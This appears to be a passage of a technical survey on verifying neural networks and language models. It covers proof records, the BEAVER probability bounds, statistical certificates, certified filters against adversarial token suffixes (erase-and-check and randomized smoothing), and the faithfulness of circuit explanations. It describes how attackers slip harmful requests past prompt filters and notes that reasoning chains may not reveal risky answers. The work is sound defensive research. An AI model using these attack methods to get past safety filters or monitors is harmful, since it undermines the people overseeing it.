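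Take the two-neuron network with output $|x|$ for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, and the claim that the output $y$ stays below 1.5. The record would list the two cases $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$. In the first case, a counterexample would need

$$1.5 \le y = x \le 1,$$

which is impossible, and the other case works the same way. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic in each one is right. It can use exact fractions, so neither a bug nor a rounding error in the verifier can slip through.

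The record grows with the number of cases, which is a problem for hard properties. The longest quadrotor proof from the work on clipping used 1.1 billion cases. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues both describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which does not require them yet. Even with such a record, the gap between real numbers and floating point would remain unless the proof accounted for rounding.

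Proof assistants are programs that go further by checking every step of a mathematical proof with a small trusted core. Murray used one called Rocq to check the theory behind the Lipschitz certifier, except for some standard facts about matrices that the proof takes as axioms. The certifier that produced the results is a separate, unverified Python program. Tobler and colleagues did verify their certifier's code, but it computes with exact fractions, which makes it extremely slow on larger networks. Murray's counterexamples also show that verified code can still rest on a false assumption about the network.

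*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network inside the proof assistant Lean. Normally an engineer writes a model in PyTorch, exports it to an exchange format and gives the exported copy to a verifier. The export can change the padding of an image or the attention mask, which determines the tokens a position may read. The verifier may then prove a true statement about a slightly different network. TorchLean uses the same definition to run the network, train it and prove things about it. Lean can interpret that definition over real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals.

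An outside verifier can still do the computationally heavy search. Lean then checks the resulting CROWN-style bounds against its own definition of the network, so an error in the search cannot produce a false theorem. George and colleagues applied this to robustness and control examples and to parts of the competition's benchmarks. They also formalized attention and proved that the mathematical specification of FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, is equivalent to the standard formula.

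The proof does not cover the code that runs on the GPU. TorchLean calls this code through marked interfaces and treats its results as output from an unverified program. A user can therefore list the assumptions behind a certificate, but for a network that runs on a GPU, they include the correctness of the code that does most of the arithmetic.

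## Guarantees about what a language model will write

Propagating bounds through every layer has so far worked only for small transformers. A verifier can handle much larger ones by running the model and reading its next-token probabilities. It loses no precision to attention and layer normalization, because it doesn't have to bound them. But the guarantee covers the responses to one prompt, or to a random sample of prompts, rather than every input in a region.

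Wadhwa and colleagues built such a verifier, BEAVER, in December 2025. Their revised version of November 2026 covers models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

### The tree of possible responses

A language model gives every possible response $s = t_1 t_2 \dots t_n$ a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\mu(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

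The responses form a tree. Its root is the empty response, each branch adds a token, and a special end token completes a response. One forward pass at a node gives the probabilities of all its branches.

The specification is a program that reads a complete response and accepts or rejects it. BEAVER bounds $P$, the total probability of the responses that this program accepts. The whole tree is far too large to explore, so BEAVER explores part of it and keeps track of the tips of that part, which together form the frontier. Each tip is an accepted response, a rejected response or an unresolved sequence, and the probabilities of all the tips add up to 1. Therefore

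$$\text{accepted} \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \text{rejected}.$$

If accepted responses have a total probability of 0.5, rejected ones 0.2 and unresolved sequences 0.3, then $P$ lies between 0.5 and 0.8, because the unresolved sequences could all lead to rejected responses or all to accepted ones.

At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved tip. If the tip is a complete response, the checking program accepts or rejects it. Otherwise BEAVER runs one forward pass and replaces the tip with its continuations. It stops when no unresolved tip has a probability above a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. This is branch and bound applied to responses, and the bounds are sound after every step.

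Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers a request to list the files in a folder. The checking program rejects any command containing `rm`, which deletes files, or any of a few other dangerous strings. The first forward pass gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12 and everything else a total of 0.13. BEAVER expands `ls`, then `ls -la`, and accepts both as complete responses, with probabilities of 0.18 and 0.30. With a tolerance of 0.08, it stops after eight forward passes, having accepted responses with a total probability of 0.58 and rejected one with a probability of 0.09, so $P$ lies between 0.58 and 0.91.

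A command containing `rm` stays unacceptable however it continues, so BEAVER can reject it as soon as the forbidden string appears. Doing so takes three fewer passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

No other order of expanding sequences reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes than BEAVER's. A continuation is never more probable than the text it continues, so every verifier of this kind has to expand all the incomplete sequences with probability above $\epsilon$, and BEAVER expands only those. Fewer than $1/\epsilon$ sequences of any given length can have probability above $\epsilon$. With responses of up to 32 tokens and $\epsilon = 0.001$, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 passes, however many parameters the model has.

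### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three tasks with 300 prompts each. In the privacy task, the prompt lists five people's email addresses and asks for a sixth person's. The program rejects a response that contains any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program that stops just before an insecure line, and the program checks for known insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence, and the classifier Detoxify scores the result. Responses can have up to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others.

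A prompt counts as risky if the rejected responses have a total probability above 10%, and safe otherwise. If the bounds are too loose to decide which, the prompt is labelled open. The table shows how many prompts fell into each category.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
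| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

In the toxicity task, the lower and upper bounds on the probability that Llama-3.3-70B would give an acceptable response averaged 2% and 24%, so on average at least 76% of its output on these prompts was toxic by Detoxify's standard. Every prompt came with hostile instructions, which in this task told the model to be rude and use vulgar language, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

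It is easier to prove a prompt risky than safe. BEAVER has to find rejected responses with a total probability of just over 10% to prove a prompt risky, but accepted responses with a total probability of 90% to prove it safe. There are often many ways to phrase an acceptable answer, each with a probability below the tolerance, which helps explain why BEAVER left 40% to 54% of the code prompts undecided.

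Verifying one prompt took about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks, with 32 prompts running at once, and 3.5 seconds on the privacy task. One graphics processor, or two for Llama-3.3-70B, finished all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes. Model size had little effect on the number of forward passes. On toxicity, Llama-3.3-70B needed 511 per prompt and Qwen3-4B needed 560.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws random responses and adds up the exact probability of each new one. This verifier proved only 34 of the toxicity prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B, using more than four times as many passes as BEAVER. Each draw requires generating a full response, and a repeated response adds nothing to the total.

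The comparison favours BEAVER because both methods must produce a proof. Suppose a model responds to a prompt with toxic text three times out of four. Ten random responses would typically include seven or eight toxic ones. If the true rate were only 10%, fewer than one in two million sets of ten would include eight or more. A user who accepts that chance of error can identify the prompt as risky with at most 320 forward passes.

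BEAVER's bounds are also too loose to rule out rare failures. On toxicity, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds ranged from 0.21 to 0.39 across the five models, so BEAVER usually cannot prove that at most one response in a thousand is toxic.

### Decoding settings, length and the checking program

The results apply to sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and greedy decoding always picks the most likely one. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B on toxicity with greedy decoding, the number of risky prompts fell from 52 to 31, the number of safe ones rose from 144 to 269, and no prompts remained undecided. BEAVER can verify any fixed decoding setting, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use a different setting.

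Two runs with identical settings gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities. BEAVER's proofs assume the probabilities it receives, so they may still not exactly match the behaviour of the running program.

Length is a more serious limit because a response that reaches 32 tokens counts as complete, so harmful text that starts at the 33rd token doesn't affect the result. Longer responses quickly become too improbable to resolve one by one. If a model gave every token of its likeliest response a probability of 0.9, the response would have a probability of 3.4% at 32 tokens but only about $10^{-23}$ at 500. Lowering the tolerance requires many more passes. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of passes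 from 219 to 6,126.

Any mistake the checking program makes also carries over to the proof. In an earlier experiment with 318 toxicity prompts, raising Detoxify's toxicity threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. The privacy check uses only the response, so it can't distinguish an address the model memorized from one it produced by following the pattern in the five examples.

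### Statistical certificates

Statistical certificates, like those of Chaudhary and colleagues, cover a distribution of prompts from which a tester draws at random. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the prompts in the distribution lead to a failure. The chance that 300 independent draws show no failure is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If a tester sees no failures in 300 prompts, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. (The two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions, gives an upper limit of 1.2%.) The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the limit, so establishing a limit of one failure in a million takes about three million prompts without a failure.

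The result holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew. An attacker searches for prompts that cause failures, so a model with a failure rate below 1% on the tester's distribution can still fail on every prompt the attacker uses. The result also depends on the decoding settings. In an example from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, random responses to one prompt included no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.

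Random sampling seldom finds very rare harmful responses, so the method in that work searches for them. It compares the model's internal activations on examples of harmful and harmless responses, and uses the difference to steer the search towards harmful text. The steering is a heuristic, but adding up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses found still gives a sound lower bound on the total probability of harm, because any missed responses could only raise the total. The bound can prove that a prompt can produce harmful responses, but not that the prompt is safe. Researchers also use a model's weights to estimate the probability of rare outputs, but without a proof that the estimates are right.

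Wadhwa and colleagues ran a version of the steered search on 50 of their toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B. It proved 20 of them risky, while BEAVER proved 47.

BEAVER's results for single prompts also support a statistical certificate. The 300 toxicity prompts were a random sample from 5,000 combinations of a sentence opening and hostile instructions. BEAVER proved 279 of them risky for Llama-3.3-70B, so with 95% confidence at least 89.5% of the combinations are risky. For the code task, the interval is 45.9% to 57.4%, but the upper end limits only the share of prompts that BEAVER can prove risky. BEAVER left 120 of the 300 code prompts undecided, so the true share of risky prompts could be much higher.

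### Whether an answer follows the written reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning before it answers, and people often read the chain to judge whether the model is safe. This works only if the answer agrees with the chain, a property Wadhwa and colleagues call faithfulness. Their test compares the text of the chain with the text of the answer, but does not check whether the chain describes the computation that produced the answer.

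They drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task from two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, then used BEAVER to bound the probability of an acceptable answer after each chain. Each bound is proved for its particular chain, but any conclusion about chains in general rests on the sample.

On toxicity, the DeepSeek model decided to refuse in 103 of its 500 chains. BEAVER proved the answer risky after six of those chains and safe after only 45. The Qwen model decided to refuse in 301 chains, and BEAVER proved the answer risky after nine of them and safe after one. It could not prove the rest either way, because a refusal has many possible wordings.

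On the code task, 49 of the DeepSeek model's chains contained a draft that passed the security check, and 11 of those were followed by a risky answer. For the Qwen model, the same happened in 80 of 164. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then included. The figures show that a reader of the chain could miss the risk, but they are not evidence that the models planned secure code and then wrote something else.

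The answer also depends on which chain the model writes. For the DeepSeek model, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so a proof about the answer after one chain can't settle whether the prompt is safe.

### Erase-and-check

Other guarantees concern a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. Attackers can often get a harmful request past a filter by adding a string of odd tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence called erase-and-check, whose guarantee has a very simple proof.

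If the attacker can add up to $d$ tokens at the end, the defence runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version with the last 1 to $d$ tokens removed. It raises an alarm if the filter flags any of these versions. One of them is the original request, so if the filter flags that request by itself, no added ending of up to $d$ tokens can hide it.

The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's ordinary detection rate on harmful requests, which can be measured without running an attack. That rate was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2, and 100% for a smaller classifier, DistilBERT, on 120 test requests. Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT on other requests from the same collection, so the 100% may not carry over to different kinds of harmful requests.

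The time the filter needs depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a 30-token prompt with up to six added tokens, the filter has to check 7 versions if the added tokens are all at the end, 166 if they form one block anywhere, and 768,212 if they can be scattered. With DistilBERT, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, while checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

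Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm on a harmless prompt. With endings of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts. The guarantee covers only added tokens. It does not cover attacks that replace a word or rephrase the request, or requests that the filter misses even without added tokens.

### Randomized smoothing

Guarantees from randomized smoothing can also cover replaced tokens. The defender makes many copies of a prompt, changes each one at random, and bases the decision on the model's results for all of them. An attack that depends on exact wording fails on many of the copies.

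SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes random characters, runs the language model on each copy, and returns a response that agrees with the majority. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of the attack string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that attacks become less successful gradually. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the success rate

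$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

After six changed characters the rate is about 4%, and it never drops below 1.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume that at most a small share of the altered copies still work for the attacker. They calculate that if that share is 5% once six characters have changed, ten copies are enough to stop the attack at least 95% of the time. The calculation is a proof, but the 5% comes from a curve fitted to known attacks on a particular model, so a new attack might succeed more often.

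Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, need no such assumption about the attack. They prove guarantees for filters built from language models, including GPT-4o. In one version, each token is masked with probability $\beta$, independently of the others. Suppose the filter flags a share $p_A$ of the copies of a harmful prompt, and an attacker then replaces $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, a copy hides all $d$ positions, and the filter then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. Only the remaining $1 - \beta^d$ of the copies can change, so the filter still flags at least

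$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

of them. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two replaced tokens, $\beta^d$ is 0.01. If the filter flagged 99.9% of the original copies, the guarantee is that it still flags 0.9%.

Such a small share is useful only if the defence raises an alarm at an even smaller one. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000. They chose it using harmless prompts from a benchmark, which doesn't give an independent estimate of how often other harmless prompts would set off the alarm. When they raised the threshold to 10%, the average certified change size fell to zero in the configurations they examined. Even at the low threshold, a filter that flagged every masked copy could be certified for at most four replaced tokens, because $0.1^4$ is above the threshold and $0.1^5$ is below it.

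The GPT-4o filter, using random replacements instead of masks, reached an average certified change of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful requests. The figure for Llama-3-8B was 1.54. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence and took a million random copies of the prompt, because the defender has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. Using 10,000 copies would have reduced the average from about 1.6 tokens to 1.4 in the configurations examined.

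A much larger radius would not necessarily be better. Chen and colleagues estimate that, on average, these short requests stay harmful under any change of up to about two tokens. A filter certified far beyond that would also have to flag harmless requests. But the certificate does not cover an attacker who rewords the whole request, which can keep its meaning while changing far more than two tokens.

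They also certified a Llama-3-8B filter against changes near the end of a prompt, where attack strings usually go. This guarantee covers an average of 6.4 replaced tokens and assumes that the attacker does not change the first ten tokens of the request. The strings added in their own attack tests were 20 tokens long.

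## How tested explanations differ from proved ones

Researchers support most explanations of a transformer's inner workings with experiments on a sample of inputs. They pick out a circuit, ablate the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

The most studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2022. It consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna threw a ball to", where the next word should be "Tom". With the other heads ablated, the right name kept on average 87% of its lead in score over the wrong one.

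Researchers often express such a result as a faithfulness score,

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{empty}}},$$

where $m$ is the average lead, or another measure of performance, and $m_{\text{empty}}$ is its value with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the model on average. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds a reverse test, in which ablating the circuit itself should do about as much damage as ablating everything.

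### Choosing the replacement values

To ablate a component, researchers replace its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on some other input, which they call resampling. Zeros remove everything the component contributes, while averages and resampled values remove only what varies between inputs.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows why this matters with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the share of earlier characters that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's value with zeros (zero ablation) breaks the model, so by this test the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the value from another input (resampling) changes nothing, so by this test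 the connection doesn't belong. An earlier comparison of automatic circuit-finding methods treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and concluded that the methods made mistakes, but all of them were perfect when judged against the resampling circuit.

Ablation can also lower performance by feeding later layers activations unlike any they received in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this spoofing, and avoids it by using the constant that keeps performance as high as possible. Pessimal ablation, which proofs use, instead picks the values that make performance as low as possible.

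### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, was an influential attempt to make these tests systematic. The researcher states a hypothesis about which part of the network computes which feature, then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies the swap should make no difference.

Suppose a network reads three numbers. A researcher claims that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, a later part checks whether either condition holds, and the third number is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the test may replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. Anything that depends on the third number may come from any input. The test makes all such swaps together, working backwards from the output. If the claim is right, the network's performance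 should not change.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Its explanations preserved 72% to 88% of the model's performance, and the most detailed one scored lowest because it allowed the most swaps. Redwood also tested a popular account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by predicting B after the sequence "A B … A". That simple account preserved only 35% of performance. A revised version, in which the head compares three consecutive tokens instead of one and receives information along more paths, preserved 86%.

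Full causal scrubbing handles every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) therefore tests only whether a connection matters, not what information it carries.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that it mainly produced negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and would rather judge methods by how well they perform on practical tasks.

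### Checking every step

Causal scrubbing measures only the final output, so an explanation can pass even if its intermediate steps differ from the model's. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require the steps to match as well. They studied a small transformer that decides whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. In their explanation, the first block reads the clauses and the second tries the possible assignments.

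The researcher must supply one translation from activations to readable values and another from those values back to activations. Four axioms must then hold on a random input with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Two require the model's translated activations to match the explanation's values, one for each step alone and the other for all steps up to that point. The other two require the final output to stay the same when the explanation's computation replaces the model's, again for one step or for all steps so far.

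Errors can add up across steps, so checking each step alone isn't enough. If each of ten steps fails on 2% of inputs, the whole explanation may fail on 20%. Palumbo and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$ from random inputs with a confidence interval. Their result is a statistical certificate for an explanation, and it has the same limits as a statistical certificate for a failure rate.

### How far the scores can be trusted

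Miller and colleagues re-tested the 26-head circuit with reasonable variations of the original method. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and resampling instead of averaging lowered it. Some combinations put the typical score above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others put it below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

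Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the right name leads by 4 and 0.5 on two prompts in the full model, and by 3 and 1 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 89%, while averaging the two ratios, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. The original 87% came from dividing averages, and averaging the ratios gave a substantially higher figure. Scores also differed widely from prompt to prompt, so the average partly reflects overshoots and undershoots that cancel.

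Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three strict statistical tests:

- The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random input.
- Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- The circuit should contain no unnecessary connections.

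Two circuits that programmers had built into a model by hand passed all three tests, but none of the four found in trained transformers did. The two from GPT-2 small, including the one for names, failed every test. Removing about 20% of the connections in the names circuit had little effect, as did removing about half of those in a circuit for comparing years. Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

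A high average can also hide a failure to explain the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored agreement separately on prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. On the names task with mean ablation, four circuits agreed with GPT-2 small on 97% to 99.5% of its correct answers but on only 11% to 42% of its errors. The original circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.956 but reproduced only 15% of the errors. On the rest, it gave the right name.

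One possible reason is that models err mostly when the margin between answers is small, so a small disturbance can flip the answer. When Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared only prompts with similar margins, several gaps shrank for larger models answering science questions, but the gaps on the names task remained.

A circuit may also not be specific to the task it is supposed to explain. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Ablating a task's own circuit usually hurt performance on the task more than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. But for circuits from one discovery method, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. For a second method, the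 difference was 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Many explanations for one network

Several incompatible explanations can all get a perfect score, and better measurements wouldn't solve this problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

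Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, 536 different assignments of logical operations to neurons fitted each circuit's activations, partly because XOR has several formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to match them to parts of the network. They found 159 matches that passed every intervention test, including at least one for each algorithm.

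Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number but still left more than one. These were all plain networks, not transformers, and nobody can list every circuit of a language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also note that having a single interpretation may not matter to a user who only wants to predict or control a model.

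### What tests do well

Tests work on models far too large for proofs, because a basic ablation takes about one forward pass per input. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested circuits in a model with 8 billion parameters.

Controls can also rule out some false positives. Each of the 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) outperformed all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends matched controls, a measure that still has room to fall, and prompts that were not used to choose the head. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports results for several kinds of ablation side by side because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

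Tests can find a fault in an explanation and confirm the repair. Zhang, Geng and colleagues showed that the names circuit failed to reproduce most of the model's errors. They then searched for the heads responsible and restored them to the circuit at 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of similar size did less well.

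Researchers can also test whether models are similar without fully explaining either one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) altered the parts of GPT-2 and Pythia models outside their known circuits for the names task and compared the resulting activations. Their similarity measure averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, which is consistent with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

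A successful ablation doesn't guarantee that other interventions will work. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a study by Hase and colleagues in which the layer where a test located a fact did not predict the best layer to edit. It also cites work in which patching changed a model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway.

### One claim, tested and proved

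Gross and colleagues trained small models to find the largest of four numbers. One claim about these models is "this head copies the token it attends to". One can use the weights to compute a 64-by-64 table of how much attending to each number raises the score of each possible answer. The head copies a number if the largest entry in that number's row is for the number itself. On average, this held for every number above about 6, and that entry exceeded the others by about 22. The exceptions hardly matter, because the largest of four random numbers is below 7 only about once in 7,000 sequences.

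The table is exact, but it doesn't fully determine how the model behaves, because the model also adds smaller terms that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues tested one of these terms, the effect of a token's position on attention, by setting it to zero. Average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. When they assumed the worst case for the omitted terms, the accuracy they could prove ranged from almost zero to about 95%, depending on the proof.

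As a simplified example of how the same model can produce such different figures, suppose copying gives the right answer a lead of 10, and five unexplained parts each add or subtract 3, equally often.

- Mean ablation sets all five to zero. The lead is always 10, and the measured accuracy is 100%.
- Resampling each part separately makes all five negative once in 32 times. The lead is then −5, so the measured accuracy is 97%.
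- Pessimal ablation makes all five negative every time, and nothing is proved.

The true accuracy depends on how the parts vary together. The model is always right if the parts are never all negative at once, and the pessimal bound is then much too low. If the parts always have the same sign, the model is wrong half the time and both tests are badly misleading. Redwood Research acknowledges that scrubbing out a harmful correlation can make an incomplete explanation look more accurate.

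| | Tested claim | Proved claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | A sample of sequences | All 16.8 million sequences |
| Unexplained parts | Zeros, averages or values from other inputs | The most harmful values that the proof has not excluded |
| What would refute it | New inputs or another ablation that lowers the score, or random components that score as well | An error in the proof, or a mismatch between the proof and the running program |
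| Cost | About one forward pass per input for a basic ablation | Grows with the vocabulary and the parts left unexplained |
| Model size reached | Billions of parameters | One layer with one head |

A failed proof does not show that an explanation is wrong, since the low bound may instead come from loose bounding. The computation required is also a serious obstacle. For the 95% bound, it grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 64 tokens gives about 260,000 combinations, while GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$, before allowing for any extra layers.

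### What a proof leaves open

More than one circuit can be proved to agree with the same network. XOR has only four exact inputs, so running a circuit on all four proves that it computes XOR on those inputs. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that can each be proved correct in this way.

A proof doesn't have to help anyone understand the model. Running a model on every possible input can prove what it does without showing how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue that a good explanation should also be simple, apply to new cases and be hard to adjust after the fact. They cite two published explanations of how networks learned the same algorithmic task, which both looked valid but describe contradictory mechanisms. They consider compact proofs promising because the approach takes many of these qualities into account.

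An average can hide an explanation's failures whether it is proved or measured. GPT-2 small made errors on 225 of the 26,000 prompts in the names test, or 0.9%. A circuit could therefore be proved to agree with the model on 99% of those prompts and still reproduce none of its errors.

The choice of inputs also limits the conclusion. If the largest number always came last in the specified sequences, a proof of perfect accuracy would hold equally for a model that copies the largest number and one that copies the last number. The two models would give different outputs if the largest number came earlier.

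## Turning an explanation of a model into a proof of its accuracy

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to calculate how well it performs without running it on every input. Gross and colleagues turned this idea into a method in 2024. They use an explanation of a model to write a compact proof of its performance, which takes much less computation to check than running the model on every input. They judge the explanation by how compact the proof is and how strong a guarantee it gives.

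### An argument and a calculation

The theorems all have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f(l, M(x))\big] \ge b.$$

Here $M$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution over inputs $x$ with correct answers $l$, and $f$ is any score that a program can compute. Gross and colleagues make all inputs equally likely and let $f$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so $b$ is a lower bound on accuracy.

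Each proof consists of a program and a theorem about it. The program reads the model's weights and returns a number. The theorem, proved once by hand, is that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a model completes the proof for that model. Gross and colleagues could therefore apply the same 102 programs to 151 models they had trained from different random starting points. If the explanation behind a program is wrong for one of these models, the program returns a low number, but the theorem still holds. The theorem treats the weights as real numbers, while the program runs in floating point, and Gross and colleagues leave that gap to future work.

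A proof is measured by its length and its tightness. The length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because the written argument is short by comparison. It doesn't include the work of studying the model to find the proof. The tightness is the proven lower bound $b$ divided by the true accuracy.

The baseline is a proof that uses no understanding of the model. Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy, and running it on half of them takes half the work and proves a lower bound of about half that accuracy. An explanation is informative to the extent that it allows a proof of higher accuracy for the same work. Jason Gross said in a podcast interview, *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way of measuring explanations because the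 proofs were so hard to get.

### How the model finds the largest number

The main test case is the one-layer, one-head transformer that names the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. It has no MLP and no layer normalization, and its vectors have 32 entries, which makes 8,320 weights in total. The model gives its answer at the last position, so only the last number's query matters. Apart from small effects of position, the scores for the 64 possible answers are

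$$\sum_j a_j \, \text{copy}(t_j) + \text{direct}(t_{\text{last}}),$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight on the number $t_j$. The row $\text{copy}(t)$ lists how much attending to $t$ adds to each answer's score, and $\text{direct}(t)$ lists what the last number contributes through the residual stream, bypassing the head.

The attention circuit gives more attention to larger numbers. A number's attention score hardly depends on the last number in the sequence, and it rises by about 1.24 on average when the number increases by 1. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so 60 receives about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.4$ times as much attention as 59 and about 12 times as much as 58. The copying circuit then gives the attended number a lead of about 22 over the average of the other answers. The direct contributions are small, averaging about 2.5 in size.

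These averages show which sequences are difficult. In (12, 60, 3, 59), 60 receives about 77% of the attention and 59 the other 23%, so 60 leads by roughly $(0.77 - 0.23) \times 22 \approx 12$. In (59, 60, 59, 59), the three copies of 59 together receive 47% of the attention, and the lead shrinks to about 1.5, which is small enough that the direct contributions could reverse it.

### Checking triples instead of whole sequences

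The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. This takes about $2^{47}$ operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92% over the 151 models.

A much shorter proof needs only the insight that the model finds its answer by attending to one number, with everything else treated as error. Fix the largest number, the last number and some wrong answer. Let $s_j$ be the attention score of number $j$, let $v_j$ be how much copying it favours the wrong answer over the right one, and let $w$ be the wrong answer's advantage from the direct contribution. The wrong answer beats the right one exactly when

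$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j + w) > 0.$$

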